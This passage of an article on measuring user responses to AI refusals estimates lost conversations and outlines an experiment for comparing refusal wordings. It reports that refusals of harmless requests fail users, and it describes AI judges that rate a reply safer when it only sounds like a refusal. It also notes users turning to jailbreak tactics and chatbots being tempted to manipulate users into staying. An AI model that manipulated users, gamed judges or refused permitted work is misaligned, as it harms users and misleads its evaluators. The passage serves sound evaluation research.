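Kireyev also divided the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo refusals by length. The drop was 16.6 points for the shorter half and 9.6 for the longer half, but length may not explain the difference. The model set the length itself, and it may have written more for requests whose users were more likely to stay anyway. Longer refusals also tend to contain more reasons and alternatives, which may be what helped. The intervals overlap here too, at 8.0 to 25.2 points for short refusals and 4.5 to 14.6 for long ones. "Short" only meant below the median of 349 characters,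 so a short refusal could still be several sentences long.

All the conversations date from 2023 to 2025, and none of the models is current. The newest, GPT-4.1 mini, showed almost no loss. Both collections came from research-related websites, whose users included many enthusiasts and testers. Developers will probably find the method more useful than these numbers.

### The cost of 10,000 refusals

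Suppose an assistant refuses 10,000 requests, and each refusal makes the user 7.6 percentage points less likely to send another message, as GPT-4o's refusals did in general traffic. Figures that Kireyev gives elsewhere imply that about 18.1% of those users would have sent another message after an answer, and that 10.5% did after the refusal.

- If the assistant had answered, about 1,810 users would have continued.
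- After the refusals, about 1,050 continue.
- The refusals therefore end about 760 conversations early. The 95% interval runs from 270 to 1,260.

Whether those 760 departures are a loss depends on what the users wanted. If their requests were harmless, the assistant failed 760 people badly enough that they left, and failed many of the others too. If they asked for forged documents, some of the 760 may have left because they accepted the refusal.

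The 1,050 who continue may not be satisfied either. Kireyev used an AI judge to classify the non-empty messages that users sent after refusals. Across the 13 precise estimates, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried jailbreak tactics such as role play or threats. Only 10% moved to a new topic. If GPT-4o's users behaved like the rest, about 820 of the 1,050 were still trying to get what it had refused.

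### Comparing two wordings

A developer who wants to compare wordings can run a proper experiment, because every user in it gets a refusal and nobody has to receive harmful help. One question worth testing is whether giving a reason stops users from asking again or gives them something to argue with. For the user who wants a forged doctor's note, the two versions could be:

- *Without a reason.* "I won't write this. I can help you write to your manager about the missed shift."
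- *With a reason.* "I won't write this, because your employer would rely on it as a real doctor's note. I can help you write to your manager about the missed shift."

The experiment could cover all requests for forged work and school documents, with the reason adapted to each. It would run as follows:

1. *Decide before wording.* The assistant first decides whether to refuse, and only then does the system assign a version. Otherwise an instruction to give reasons might change which requests the assistant refuses, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.
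2. *Check the replies.* The developer generates several replies per request in each version and confirms that all of them refuse. One reply isn't enough. At the most random setting that Larsen tested, a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the model's usual decision only 90% of the time. Li and colleagues' coding scheme can confirm that the versions differ only in the reason.
3. *Assign users, not messages.* Each user always sees the same version, and the main analysis starts from their first refusal.
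4. *Choose the main outcome in advance.* Here it is whether the user asks for the forged document again within 24 hours, in any conversation. Users who leave stay in the count.
5. *Classify messages blind.* Whoever sorts the users' next messages shouldn't know which version each user saw. A new fact, such as "a doctor did examine me", needs its own category, because it isn't just pressure.
6. *Survey a random sample.* A good test of understanding is to ask whether the assistant would write the note if it had the clinic's name. Anyone who says yes has misunderstood the refusal.
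7. *Watch for leaks.* The developer stops the test if users in either group start getting forged documents more often.

The number of users needed depends on how common repeat requests are and how small a difference the developer wants to detect. For each group, the usual formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of users who ask again in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose 10% of users ask again when the refusal gives no reason, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 8%. The test needs 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,200 users per group. Detecting a fall to 9% would take about 13,500 per group, so products with few users can test only for large effects.

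Counting every refusal as a separate observation would overstate the sample size, because a few persistent users can supply many of them. When Kireyev allowed for repeat users, the margin of error for GPT-3.5 Turbo became 6.55 times as wide. Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, those conversations provided about as much information as 43 times fewer independent ones.

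The survey will be less precise. If 5% of users respond, each group will have about 160 answers, enough to detect a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale if the ratings have a typical spread (a standard deviation of 1.5). People with strong feelings are also more likely to respond, so the developer should compare response rates between the groups before trusting the averages.

A refusal style may improve one measure and worsen another. Giving a reason, for example, might make users rate the refusal as fairer but also lead more of them to argue. The developer should decide beforehand how much extra arguing would be acceptable and reject any version that leads to more forged documents, even if users like it.

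### When staying longer is a bad sign

Engagement can rise when a product gets worse. Kohavi and colleagues (2012) describe a bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave users very poor results during an experiment. Judging the experiment only by searches per user, which rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user, which rose by more than 30%, would have meant keeping the bug. Both presumably rose because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements.

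In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in chatbot conversations. They asked 26 students to submit ChatGPT conversations and describe how each had gone. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those that ended after one reply. The students gave an average satisfaction rating of 4.19 out of 5, yet 23% of the conversations had failed. This small pilot had 194 usable conversations, and only one of the failures involved a refusal or a limit on what ChatGPT could do. Still, the gap between satisfaction and success is a good reason to ask users whether they got what they needed as well as how satisfied they were.

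Rewarding an assistant for keeping users after a refusal could easily make its refusals worse. The assistant might learn to hedge so that users keep trying, or to make leaving feel awkward. Kireyev cites experiments by De Freitas and colleagues in which emotionally manipulative goodbyes from companion apps made users stay longer. Kireyev also warns that developers could misuse the refusal estimates to justify refusing fewer harmful requests.

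Praise from users can mislead too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that many of the prompts that had led to praise for a chatbot were jailbreak attempts. Users were praising the model to encourage it to go further. A system that counted this praise as approval would reward replies it should prevent.

### Biased ratings

Ratings avoid some of these problems, but they reflect what the rater likes, which may not be a good refusal. Nahar and colleagues found that users can prefer false answers to refusals, and the reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested often ranked partial compliance last. Developers also use language models as judges because they are cheap and fast, but these judges have their own biases.

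Pasch's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes showed how much people dislike ethical refusals. For *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch gave the same pairs of replies to two AI judges. The table shows how much each type of refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning, adjusted for the reply's length and the type of reply it competed against.

| Judge | Ethical refusal | Technical refusal |
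|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 32 points | 20 points |
| GPT-4o | 12 points | 20 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 23 points | 29 points |

Both AI judges were more lenient than people towards ethical refusals but not towards technical ones. Pasch suggests that models trained to be cautious give cautious responses higher ratings. The human voters aren't necessarily right, since people who have just failed to get help are unlikely to be neutral about whether they should have got it. But a developer who used GPT-4o to predict users' reactions would badly underestimate how much they dislike ethical refusals.

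AI judges can also rate a reply as safer because it sounds like a refusal, even when its content is just as harmful. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added a sentence to the start of chatbot replies, apologising and saying that the chatbot couldn't respond. The rest of each reply was unchanged, so a harmful one was still just as harmful. They asked 11 models which version was safer. The right answer was always a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the version with the apology. Command R leaned the other way, and the larger Command R Plus was hardly affected. The effect was smaller when the judges compared replies from two different models, but adding the apology to one model's replies still raised that model's win rate by 10 points or more for five of the 11 judges.

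The judges were models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. A developer can repeat the test on its own judge by scoring pairs of replies that are identical except for an added apology or moral remark. If the scores differ, the judge is unsuitable for comparing refusal styles, because the styles differ in these same features.

Stress might also bias human raters in a way that is harder to notice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who rate replies under prolonged stress may come to prefer different ones, perhaps those that offer immediate emotional reassurance. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction. Collecting more ratings wouldn't cancel that error, and a model trained on them would learn the shifted preference. This is still a hypothesis, though the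 paper includes a plan for testing it. A simple precaution is to show each rater the two wordings in random order and mix them evenly through every shift. Tiredness or distress should then affect both wordings alike, which protects the comparison between them but not their average scores.
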